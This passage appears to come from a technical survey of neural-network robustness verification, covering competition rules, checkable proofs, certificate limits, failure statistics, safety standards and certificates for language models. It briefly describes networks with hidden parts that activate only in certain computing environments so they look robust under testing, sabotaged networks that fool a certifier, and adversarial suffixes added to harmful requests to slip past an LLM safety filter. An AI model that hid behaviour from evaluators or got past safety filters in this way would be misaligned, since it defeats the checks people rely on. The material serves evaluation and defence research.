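Counterexamples can also be wrong, and in earlier competitions the organisers accepted some that slightly exceeded the stated limits. Suppose the radius is 8/255 and the nearest adversarial example lies just beyond it. One tool could correctly prove the image robust, while another submitted that example and also received credit. Ladner and colleagues changed the check for 2026, so the input must now meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overturns any rival tool's proof. A counterexample that only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation still earns full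 points but does not overturn a rival's proof.

An image with a computed margin of −0.00005 would refute a proof of robustness, but one with a margin of 0.00005 would not. Both would earn points, so two tools can receive full points for opposite answers to the same question. The organisers' rule makes the verdict reproducible, but they acknowledge that their reference program rounds too, so a borderline counterexample might fail on another computer.

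### Proofs that another program can check

Users don't have to trust the verifier if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. The earlier proof for the network with two ReLU units is a small example. It split the input range at x = 0 and showed that the margin is at least 0.8 on each side.

A checker has to confirm only that the cases cover every x and that the arithmetic in each is right, however the verifier chose the cases. For larger networks, the verifier's proof assumes that a counterexample exists and lists multipliers that make the resulting constraints add up to a contradiction.

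In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier on top of Marabou that writes such proofs in a standard format. A separate program, Carcara, checks them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs were valid. On a benchmark called CERSYVE, the parallel version of PICID produced ten proofs, all of which would have looked like successes without the checker. Carcara accepted six, rejected two, and found gaps in the other two that PICID itself had marked as unproved. In one case, PICID had reported a proof where Marabou found a counterexample, and the gaps showed which parts of the search might contain the mistake.

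These checks are still limited to small networks, with 64 to 1,024 units in the tests. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the parallel version proved 110 properties. Checking a proof took about 17 minutes on average, and 11 checks ran out of time or memory. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, proved 135 properties, but its own checker, which relies on floating-point arithmetic, confirmed only 58 of them.

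PICID's proofs don't cover the preprocessing that turns the network into equations. If that step went wrong, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong problem. This worry is realistic because Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found a general-purpose logic solver that produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. Even an exact proof describes the network in real arithmetic, so checking it doesn't remove the rounding problem.

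The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker used floating-point arithmetic. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers for general-purpose solvers. But a checker is small enough to verify formally, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers nearly infeasible for a mature verifier. That paper also describes the first certified proof checker for neural networks. *TorchLean* (2026) treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks their bounds with a small program in the proof language Lean.

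A verified checker can still be wrong if its specification is incomplete. Philipp had AI agents write and verify checkers, then tested the checkers by inserting faults. In an early version of one checker, swapping two exit commands produced a program that still passed verification but printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. He extended the specification to cover those commands and now publishes a list of everything users still have to trust.

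### What a correct certificate covers

Even if the arithmetic and the software are correct, a certificate covers only one input, one norm and one radius. In the earlier example, certified accuracy was 41% on a thousand images. It would probably be between 38% and 44% on new images from the same population, but one would have to run the verifier on them to find out which ones it can certify. The 41% figure cannot be used to estimate certified accuracy on other kinds of images.

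Cullen and colleagues derive how much of a certificate carries over from one norm to another. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every ℓ∞ change only up to size r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, that limit is 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Larger ℓ∞ changes may still be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover all of them. It usually doesn't cover rotations and shifts either, because moving a picture sideways by even one pixel can turn black pixels white at sharp edges, which is the largest ℓ∞ change possible.

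Cullen and colleagues' main objection, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a stop sign by 20/255, so that the network reads it as a speed limit. A verifier may then correctly prove that no further change of up to 8/255 alters this wrong answer. In an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a certificate for every input at every radius.

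Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test images because researchers know the right labels, but nobody has the labels once the network is in use. *Position* therefore concludes that the only reliable information an operator gets is that an input has no certificate.

This objection goes too far if the attacker is limited to the certified radius. Distance is symmetric, as in the argument for Counter-Attack. If an altered image has a certificate at 8/255 and the attacker changed it by no more than that, the original lies inside the certified region and has the same predicted class. The operator can't tell whether anyone tampered with the image, but knows that any tampering did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against such an attacker. Their objection still holds for attackers who make larger changes, and for images that the network would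 have misclassified anyway. Both cases matter in practice, since researchers often choose 8/255 by convention and few real attackers have to stay within it.

Recognising altered inputs would be difficult for any method. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows that a robust detector could be turned into a robust, though inefficient, classifier. For most of the detectors it examines, the claimed performance would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known. Those claims seem more likely to have been wrong.

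Certificates may even help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses them to guide an attack. An attacker who knows that the predicted class cannot change within some distance of an input can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This precaution matters less under the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows the whole network and could often compute the certificates anyway.

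Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to *Position*, but it answers two objections itself. The first is that a partial guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues respond that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates provide only the appearance of security. The second is that certification is still a tool for specialists, who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that other people will eventually rely on it and may misread it. They offer no measurements of how users behave, so their warning about users is plausible but not established. It is also a reason to describe certificates carefully, but not a reason to prefer a robustness score.

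### How the errors compare

These limits don't give attacks an advantage over proofs on the same threat model. Accuracy under AutoAttack also depends on a norm, a radius and a set of test images, and an image that survives an attack may already have been altered or misclassified. Attacks do have an advantage on other threat models, because an evaluator can try rotations, shifts or new lighting on any system that runs, while a proof for those changes needs a method designed for them.

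Attacks also run on the real program, so their results reflect its rounding. If an attack on the deployed system succeeds, the counterexample is genuine, whatever a verifier reported. But both methods can fail on a network with a hidden part that activates only in certain computing environments. If an evaluator attacks the network on a computer where that part stays inactive, the network will appear normal and robust.

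The errors differ most in what people can do about them. A false certificate means that one of the proof's assumptions was false, for instance that rounding is negligible or that Gurobi is right when it reports no solution. Researchers can state these assumptions, test them and sometimes remove them. With Murray's extra term D, the certifier rejected every certificate he had refuted. A bug fix in a shared library corrects the later proofs of every tool that adopts it. When a pool of attacks misses an adversarial example, a stronger pool may find it, but nobody knows how many others the stronger pool misses.

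A fair comparison between verifiers and attacks must allow for bugs in the verifier. Nobody knows how many remain, and an untested verifier may well be wrong more often than a strong pool of attacks. Checking each proof independently addresses this problem, because only the proof checker, a much smaller program, then has to be trusted. A failed attack produces nothing similar to check, since rerunning it confirms only that the same search fails again.

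An assessor can test a verifier's assumptions by attacking certified images in the environment where the network will operate. One successful attack proves that the certificate is false for that system and gives developers a case to investigate. Murray's search for ordinary image files was a test of this kind, but it ran on test computers. It exposed all three sabotaged networks, even though each had kept nearly all of its original accuracy and the certifier's code was formally verified.

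## Evidence needed before a measure could replace a proof

Proofs can rest on false assumptions, so a measure wouldn't have to be perfect to be worth using in place of one. The evidence it needs depends on the claim, and ranking two networks by robustness takes much less evidence than ruling out every failure on an input.

| Claim | Evidence that would be enough | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
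| Network A is more robust than network B | Correct orderings of many independent pairs of similar networks, including networks trained to score well | How robust either network is |
| At most a share p of inputs are vulnerable | About 3/p random inputs from a stated population, each settled exactly, with no vulnerable input among them | Which inputs are vulnerable, and how easily an attacker can find them |
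| This input has no adversarial example within ε | A certificate, or a proved limit on how far the measure can exceed d* | Whether the prediction is correct, and what changes outside the threat model would do |

A measure is needed to rank two networks only when their ranges overlap, where each range runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack. Nobody can then check the ranking directly, so evidence for the measure has to come from pairs whose ranges don't overlap.

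RDI agreed with its designers' attacks on all 91 pairs of networks they tested, but the pairs are not independent because some share a network. If they were independent, the result would put RDI's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The pairs came from only 36 networks, which form at most 17 pairs with no network in common. Seventeen correct pairs are compatible with an error rate of up to 16% at the same confidence level. The overlapping pairs add some information, but all 91 together provide much less than 91 independent trials would.

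### Counting failures

Suppose that a share p of the inputs in some population are vulnerable and we draw n of them at random. The probability that none of the n is vulnerable is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. After 100 such operations, the true risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

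Showing that fewer than 1 input in 10,000 is vulnerable requires testing about 30,000 inputs without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a vulnerability rate of 3 in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that each trial has a definite outcome, which a failed attack does not provide. If the attack misses a share m of vulnerable inputs, n failed attacks show only that

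p ≤ 3 / [n(1 − m)].

Nobody knows m for a new network, and with 30,000 failed attacks this limit is 1.1 in 10,000 if m is 10% but 1 in 100 if m is 99%.

The most promising use of a measure may be to combine it with a complete verifier, which can determine whether an input is robust. Suppose an operator takes 30,000 random inputs that the measure passes, and the verifier proves all of them robust. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1 in 10,000 of the inputs that the measure passes are vulnerable. The operator could then use the measure alone on millions of further inputs from the same population. This works only for a network on which the verifier can decide nearly every input, because each undecided input has to count as a possible failure.

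None of this limits an attacker who can test images in advance and reuse one that the network misclassifies. If 1 image in 10,000 is vulnerable, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding at least one among 30,000, provided the attack works on it.

Sampling changes to a single image provides even less evidence. If 30,000 random changes within ε all leave the decision the same, then at most about 1 in 10,000 of the allowed changes alters it. But at a radius of 8/255, that fraction of a CIFAR-10 image's allowed versions can still be at least 10^3,775 images.

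### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors had to do the same calculation long before neural networks were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

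Fast testing helps if the system receives few inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, which testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. Neural networks run quickly, but a vision system that handles ten images a second receives 360,000 in ten hours. To meet the same target, it could fail on no more than about 3 images in 10¹⁵. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 10¹⁵ images without a failure. At a million images a second, the testing would take 34 years, and it would require about 10¹⁵ independent images with known correct answers.

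Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for a further t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

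A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again, so showing even odds of surviving another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure.

Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer has to be almost fully convinced that the system meets the target before the test begins. A good robustness score could in principle justify such a belief, but only if the score itself had an exceptionally strong record.

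Littlewood and Strigini also explain why redundancy helps less than one might hope. When several teams write the same program independently, the versions still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail too. This may be another reason the attacks in a pool often miss the same adversarial examples.

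If someone discovers an error in a proof, the system's true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high, because the proof gives no other information about it. This is a good reason to test certified systems too, but it doesn't make testing any better at detecting very rare failures.

### Planted examples

Evaluators can also create cases with known answers by planting an adversarial example and checking whether an attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) designed such a test for attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

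1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the radius ε and others at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Run all these points through the network as far as its last layer, and record their feature vectors.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put the inner points in one class and the outer points in another. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
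4. Attack the modified network, starting from the original image. Every outer point is an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find at least one.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If these succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. Other attacks had already broken 11 of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test, including those of the two newly broken defences. For one of them, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because part of the network kept updating during the attack. After the researchers fixed this error and increased the number of attack steps, the attack scored 100% on the test, and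 the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One attacked the class the network predicted instead of the correct class, so on a misclassified image the attack could correct the network's mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the modified network always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

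The evaluator can adjust the difficulty, for instance by drawing more inner points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the result with random search. This lets evaluators look for a version that their attack passes, so they should report the settings they tried.

The test can bound how often an attack misses planted examples. If the attack succeeds on all of 300 images, its miss rate on planted examples is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Its miss rate on the adversarial examples that the network already had, which is m in the formula above, may still be far higher. Zhou and colleagues note that the planted examples were not designed to stay hidden from strong attacks, unlike the ones in SoundnessBench. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement for an evaluation, although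 failing it is good evidence against one.

### Training-time canaries

Jung and Szyller's canaries, which are deliberately mislabelled training images, test how much weaker a network can be on its worst images than on average. A conventional attack succeeded at similar rates against three kinds of adversarial training, on 35% to 39% of ordinary images. But a targeted attack could restore the original label of 64% to 91% of the learned canaries, depending on the kind of training.

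Canaries cannot bound d* for ordinary images. An auditor also has to retrain the network with the canaries included, so the results apply more to the training method than to the particular network an operator will use.

Canaries offer a simple check on a robustness measure, which should rate them as fragile. Certificates passed this check. For a network with randomized smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attack never restored a canary's original label with a change inside its certified radius.

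This is a fairly weak test of the certificates themselves. In the run with 500 canaries (1% of the training images), the smoothed network learned the wrong label for 234. Finding no counterexample among those 234 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of counterexamples this attack can find is below about 1.3%. The certificates rely mainly on a theorem, but a measure without a theorem would have to rely on tests like this.

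### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when it would take years to find out whether a drug saves lives. They may instead use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), proposed the strict criterion that a surrogate should capture the whole effect of the treatment on that outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome.

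Correlation with the outcome is not enough to meet this criterion, as Thomas Fleming and David DeMets argued in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers later ran a large trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. A drug can improve a surrogate, such as heart rhythm, without affecting the disease, or can do harm that the surrogate does not reflect.

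For networks, the training method is like the treatment, the score is like the surrogate, and true robustness is like the outcome. Accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack, fails Prentice's criterion. Two of Gomes's networks, trained in different ways, had almost the same accuracy under FGSM, but under AutoAttack one had 39% accuracy and the other had 0%. Capping a network's output raises its RDI without moving any class boundary, much as a drug might improve the surrogate without improving the outcome.

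The comparison with medicine is inexact in three ways. Drug trials usually measure an average effect, and nobody searches for the patient on whom a drug will work worst. Deaths also become known eventually, so researchers can compare a surrogate with the real outcome across many trials, whereas d* may never be known for a large network. But network researchers can run experiments that would be unethical in medicine, such as training thousands of bad networks and testing each one as often as they like.

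### A validation protocol

A convincing study of a robustness measure would take advantage of this freedom. It could follow these steps.

1. State the claim, the threat model, the class of networks and the population of inputs. Fix the decision rule at the same time. For example, the rule might accept the measure only if a verifier proves robust all of 30,000 random inputs that the measure passes.
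2. Obtain reference distances. Use d* wherever a solver can compute it. Elsewhere, use a certified lower bound together with the shortest distance that any attack found.
3. Test the measure on whole families of networks that played no part in its design or calibration. Hold out architectures and training methods as well as images.
4. Include networks that people have trained to score well without becoming robust, and networks with hidden counterexamples. The people who train them should know exactly how the measure works.
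5. Report the largest overestimate in each family, and how often overestimates exceed several stated sizes, alongside the correlation.
6. Repeat the tests at several network sizes, and predict the error at each new size before measuring it.
7. Apply the decision rule, and count every undecided case as a failure. Repeat the study if the training method or the software changes.

Fixing the rule first prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards, as GREAT Score's designers could do with their four output layers.

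Close lower and upper bounds on d* can replace its exact value for many inputs. Suppose a measure estimates d* at 8.5/255 for an image, the certified lower bound is 8.3/255 and an attack succeeded at 8.8/255. We don't know the exact error, but the measure overestimates d* by at most 0.2/255. If the certified bound were 5/255, the overestimate could be up to 3.5/255. Networks with certified training often have tight bounds, but a study limited to them would provide little evidence about networks that nobody can verify, where a measure is most needed.

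For a claim about new kinds of network, each network family counts as one trial, however many images are tested. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method with a perfect record, and it also applies to a measure that has worked on every family so far. Starting from ignorance, the probability that the measure will work on the next family after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 families, there is still a 4.5% chance that the next one is an exception. We can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of families are exceptions, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 families without a failure.

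Even these figures assume that researchers draw the families at random from the class they care about, but in practice people test the architectures and training methods that others have published. Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software projects, and there seems to be none for networks either. The networks in step 4 partly make up for the lack of random sampling. Even if they are not chosen at random, one fragile network with a high score is enough to show that the measure cannot support a claim of no failures across that class.

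The 3/n rule also applies to the largest error. If a study measures the error on n random inputs, then with 95% confidence at most 3/n of further inputs from the same population have an error larger than the largest one measured. Marro and Lombardi started with about 2,300 images for each dataset, so on any one network their largest observed error could bound the error for all but 1 in 770 images at best. Bounding it for all but 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 images.

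Changes in average error with network size are easy to miss. Suppose the error grew by 10% with each doubling in size. It would rise by about two thirds between Marro and Lombardi's smallest and largest networks, and differences between architectures and training methods could easily hide that increase. ResNet-18 has roughly 140 times as many parameters as their largest network, so the error would nearly double from there. This assumes steady growth, but the error could also jump with a new kind of layer.

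None of the measures examined has completed all these steps. Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact distances comes closest, but they checked their correction on new images, not new networks. Dziugaite and colleagues reported worst results across many pairs of set-ups, but for ordinary generalization, not robustness. A measure that passed the whole protocol could support claims about rankings and failure rates within the class tested, but showing that a particular input has no adversarial example would still require a proof.

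### From an estimate to a guarantee

The missing proof need not give the exact distance. Suppose M(x) is a measure that estimates d*(x), and someone proves that

M(x) ≤ d*(x) + e

for every network and input in a stated class. Then any input with M(x) above ε + e has a d* above ε. If e is 0.3/255, a score of 8.5/255 certifies robustness at 8/255. The limit e has to come from a theorem or a sound computation. If it is only the largest error that someone has observed, some inputs may exceed it, and an attacker can look for them.

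A probabilistic guarantee can hold against an attacker if the attacker doesn't control the source of the randomness. In randomized smoothing, the evaluator draws random noise after receiving the input, so the small error probability applies to whatever input the attacker chose. If a calibrated measure is wrong on 1% of images, that rate depends on how the images are selected, which the attacker can control.

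Probabilistic verification bounds how often a network fails under a stated distribution of inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of inputs on which a network is not robust, and aims for an error below a chosen limit with a chosen confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error below one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 random inputs, and an error below 1 in 10,000 takes about 184 million.

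For each of these inputs, they also estimate the share of nearby points that the network gets wrong, assuming that the margins at those points follow a normal distribution. If the average margin is four standard deviations above zero, this implies that the network gets about 3 in 100,000 nearby points wrong. A narrow notch like the one in network B would hardly change the average or the standard deviation, so the estimate could miss it. They correct the estimates by using a more careful sampling method on some inputs, but Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the random choice of inputs, not for errors caused by assuming a normal distribution. Their criterion also lets the user allow a small share of wrong answers around each input, so an input with a known adversarial example can count as robust.

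*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) builds sampling into a verifier. Linear bound propagation needs a range for the input to each ReLU unit, and the proved ranges are often much too wide. The method replaces them with the smallest and largest values seen at random points within the allowed set. The tighter ranges gave certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as those of strict verifiers, with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

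To cover a share R of the allowed set with confidence ψ, their formula requires

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R)

samples for each unit. For R = 99.99% and ψ = 95%, this is about 30,000, the same as the 3/n rule gives. But the formula is correct only for one end of the range. With a single sample, the smallest and largest values are the same, so the range is a single point, yet the formula still gives it some chance of covering most of the set. Covering both ends takes about 47,000 samples, which is a modest correction.

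More seriously, the guarantee leaves out a small share of the allowed changes, and an attacker can choose from that share. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that this basic result does not limit how far the values for those changes may exceed the range. They therefore also bound this excess using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that CLEVER relies on. They present their method as a complement to formal verification, for cases where a strict verifier returns no result.

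*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on a failure rate without relying on samples, assuming that the inputs follow a known Gaussian distribution.

1. Start with a box in the input space that contains almost all the probability.
2. Use random samples to guess where safe inputs give way to unsafe ones, and cut the box into smaller boxes along that boundary.
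3. Run the verifier CROWN on each small box to prove that all of it is safe or all of it is unsafe.
4. Add up the probabilities of the proved boxes. Then return to step 2 with the most probable undecided box.

The total for the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Poor samples can lead to bad cuts and leave more boxes undecided, but they can't make the bounds wrong. For one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the method proved that the probability of a safe output was between 92.3% and 97.2%, so the failure rate was between 2.8% and 7.7%.

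These bounds hold only if the inputs follow the assumed Gaussian distribution and CROWN is sound. An attacker's inputs would not follow that distribution, so the bounds apply only to accidental disturbances such as sensor noise. The bounds are also still wide. The gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points on nine ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each, and 8 to 65 points on networks that control a rocket landing, which have nine. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a small image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs.

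## What safety standards and assessments accept today

Standards bodies and lawmakers ask for much weaker evidence than the validation protocol above would produce. The main European and international documents accept test results as evidence of robustness, and none of them requires a proof, though they don't treat the two as equivalent. Passing a test can therefore qualify a network as robust under a standard, or help its developer comply with a law, even if nobody has shown that the network has no adversarial examples.

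### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a joint series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods. Its introduction says that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness under varying conditions, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". It also says that a formal method can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, and that these methods can have trouble with large networks.

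Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to whether a measure can replace a proof. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3 in December 2025. By mid-2026 the vote on the draft had closed, but ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as under development.

Under the draft, a developer must describe the conditions in which the network will operate and the changes to its input that it should withstand. Before testing, the developer sets a threshold for the failure rate and justifies it. For tests that apply a known kind of change, the network "shall be considered robust along that property" if its failure rate is below the threshold. The draft gives no figure for the threshold, so a network that fails 6% of the tests can be called robust if the developer chose 10% but not if the developer chose 5%.

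The draft covers adversarial examples very briefly. Under it, a developer can measure the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under changes up to a fixed size, using methods such as FGSM or PGD. The draft doesn't specify a number of steps or restarts, or call for adaptive attacks. A developer who used only FGSM could report a misclassification rate of 27% for one of the networks that Gomes trained, although the rate under PGD was 100%.

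ISO/IEC are more careful about attack-independent measures. Their draft describes a method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does. They recommend using such methods to compare networks, "and not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness", and give the same advice about scores based on the curvature of a network's output. This advice is close to what the evidence supports, though even comparisons can fail when the networks differ in architecture or training.

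Some of the draft's other advice is weaker. It suggests that low entropy, meaning confident predictions, indicates a more robust network. But confidence is as easy to inflate here as it is for GREAT Score, and adversarial training usually lowers confidence. The draft also says that statistical methods can explore the entire input space, though no sample of images comes close to covering it. The same sentence says these methods "are not sound", so the draft gives developers no basis for presenting a passed test as a proof.

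The draft handles rounding better than most verifiers do. If a developer moves a network to different hardware or software, the assessment must account for changes in precision and in the order of calculations, where applicable. Szász and colleagues used these changes to make a network behave differently from what had been proved about it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. These include remote biometric identification and safety components of certain regulated products. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the wording after amendments in July 2026. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and developers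 may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans.

The Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue. Where appropriate, the developer's solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use them. A network that an attacker can easily fool might therefore still be acceptable if the rest of the system detects the attack or limits its effects. Article 15 does not mention any norm, radius, success rate or formal proof.

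Article 13 also requires the developer to tell users what level of robustness to expect. The instructions must state the level against which the developer "tested and validated" the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An honest statement for an image classifier would name the attacks used in testing and the perturbation radius. The developer could add a certified accuracy, but the Act doesn't require one.

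These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

One reason for the delay is that the supporting standards are late. They matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted exceptional measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. By October 2026, only one harmonised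 standard had appeared, on quality management. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page at the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness.

The draft most relevant to adversarial examples is *prEN 18282*, CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity standard. It went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker is assumed to know, red-team testing (in which people play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. It states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the developer may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation.

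If the EU cites the final version of this standard, passing its tests could help a developer obtain the presumption of conformity. None of the other documents comes closer to accepting tests in place of proof. However, the presumption would concern compliance with the law, and an adversarial example found later would not contradict it, because the standard does not guarantee that none exist.

### Aviation guidance and the NIST taxonomy

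Aviation has its own safety law, and the AI Act applies to the sector only indirectly. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended that law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The amendment binds those who write the rules, and manufacturers will not know what it means for them until the rules are written.

In the meantime, manufacturers can use guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. An applicant should verify that a trained model is stable under small changes to its input and robust in adverse conditions, within a defined operating domain. For the most part, the applicant must justify how densely it tests that domain, and the agency decides whether to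 accept the justification. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also published a study in 2023 of how formal methods could supply part of the evidence.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a taxonomy. It sets no test to pass and leaves developers to decide how much evidence is enough. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, which helps developers write a threat model. NIST names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient defences against adversarial examples, and notes that each lowers accuracy or requires more computation.

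### Why a radius fits text poorly

All these documents have to cover language models as well as image classifiers, but the usual definition of robustness does not suit text well. A pixel value can change by 1/255, which nobody will notice. The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a token, which is a word or piece of a word. That can reverse the meaning, as when "the brakes are safe" becomes "the brakes are unsafe". A good model should then change its answer, but the definition of local robustness would count the new answer as a failure.

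A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, but a ball of radius ε around those numbers is an unnatural way to limit changes to text. Most points in the ball correspond to no text that anyone could type, and a harmless rewording may lie far outside it. Limiting how many tokens change is more natural, but the number of possible changes grows quickly with the limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²³ ways to replace three tokens in a prompt of 1,000.

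The attacker's limits are different too. Someone who wants a language model to help with a forbidden task can write any prompt, with no need to stay close to a particular one. Success is also harder to define. Evaluators can easily check whether an image classifier's decision changed, but deciding whether a page of text is harmful takes judgment. They often use another language model to judge the text, and that model also makes mistakes.

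Tests that make specific changes to the input avoid some of these problems. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, then checking whether the output changes. Another test adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a sentiment classifier does not become much less confident that the text is positive. Each test defines the correct behaviour, so it doesn't need a radius. The pass rate on such tests is good evidence of how well a network handles typing errors, but little evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker.

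### Certificates for language and vision-language models

Nobody can run a complete verifier on a frontier language model. These models are transformers, like the two small vision networks that the winner of the 2026 verification competition had great difficulty verifying, and some have more than a million times as many parameters.

Existing certificates treat the model as a black box and prove a property of a procedure built around it. For text classifiers, researchers have adapted randomized smoothing by hiding words instead of adding noise. Suppose the procedure makes many copies of a text, keeps each word with a probability of 10%, and takes a vote over the model's answers. If an attacker replaces three words, a copy is unaffected when all three are hidden, so the model's answer can change on at most 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the copies. A class with 80% of the vote keeps at least 52.9% and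 still wins. With four replaced words, the limit rises to 34.4% and the proof fails. The model also has to classify texts with about nine tenths of their words missing, which may work for telling a good review from a bad one but not for following instructions.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes another certificate, for a filter that screens requests before the model sees them. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter.

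1. Run the filter on the request as received.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Continue until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Reject the request if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

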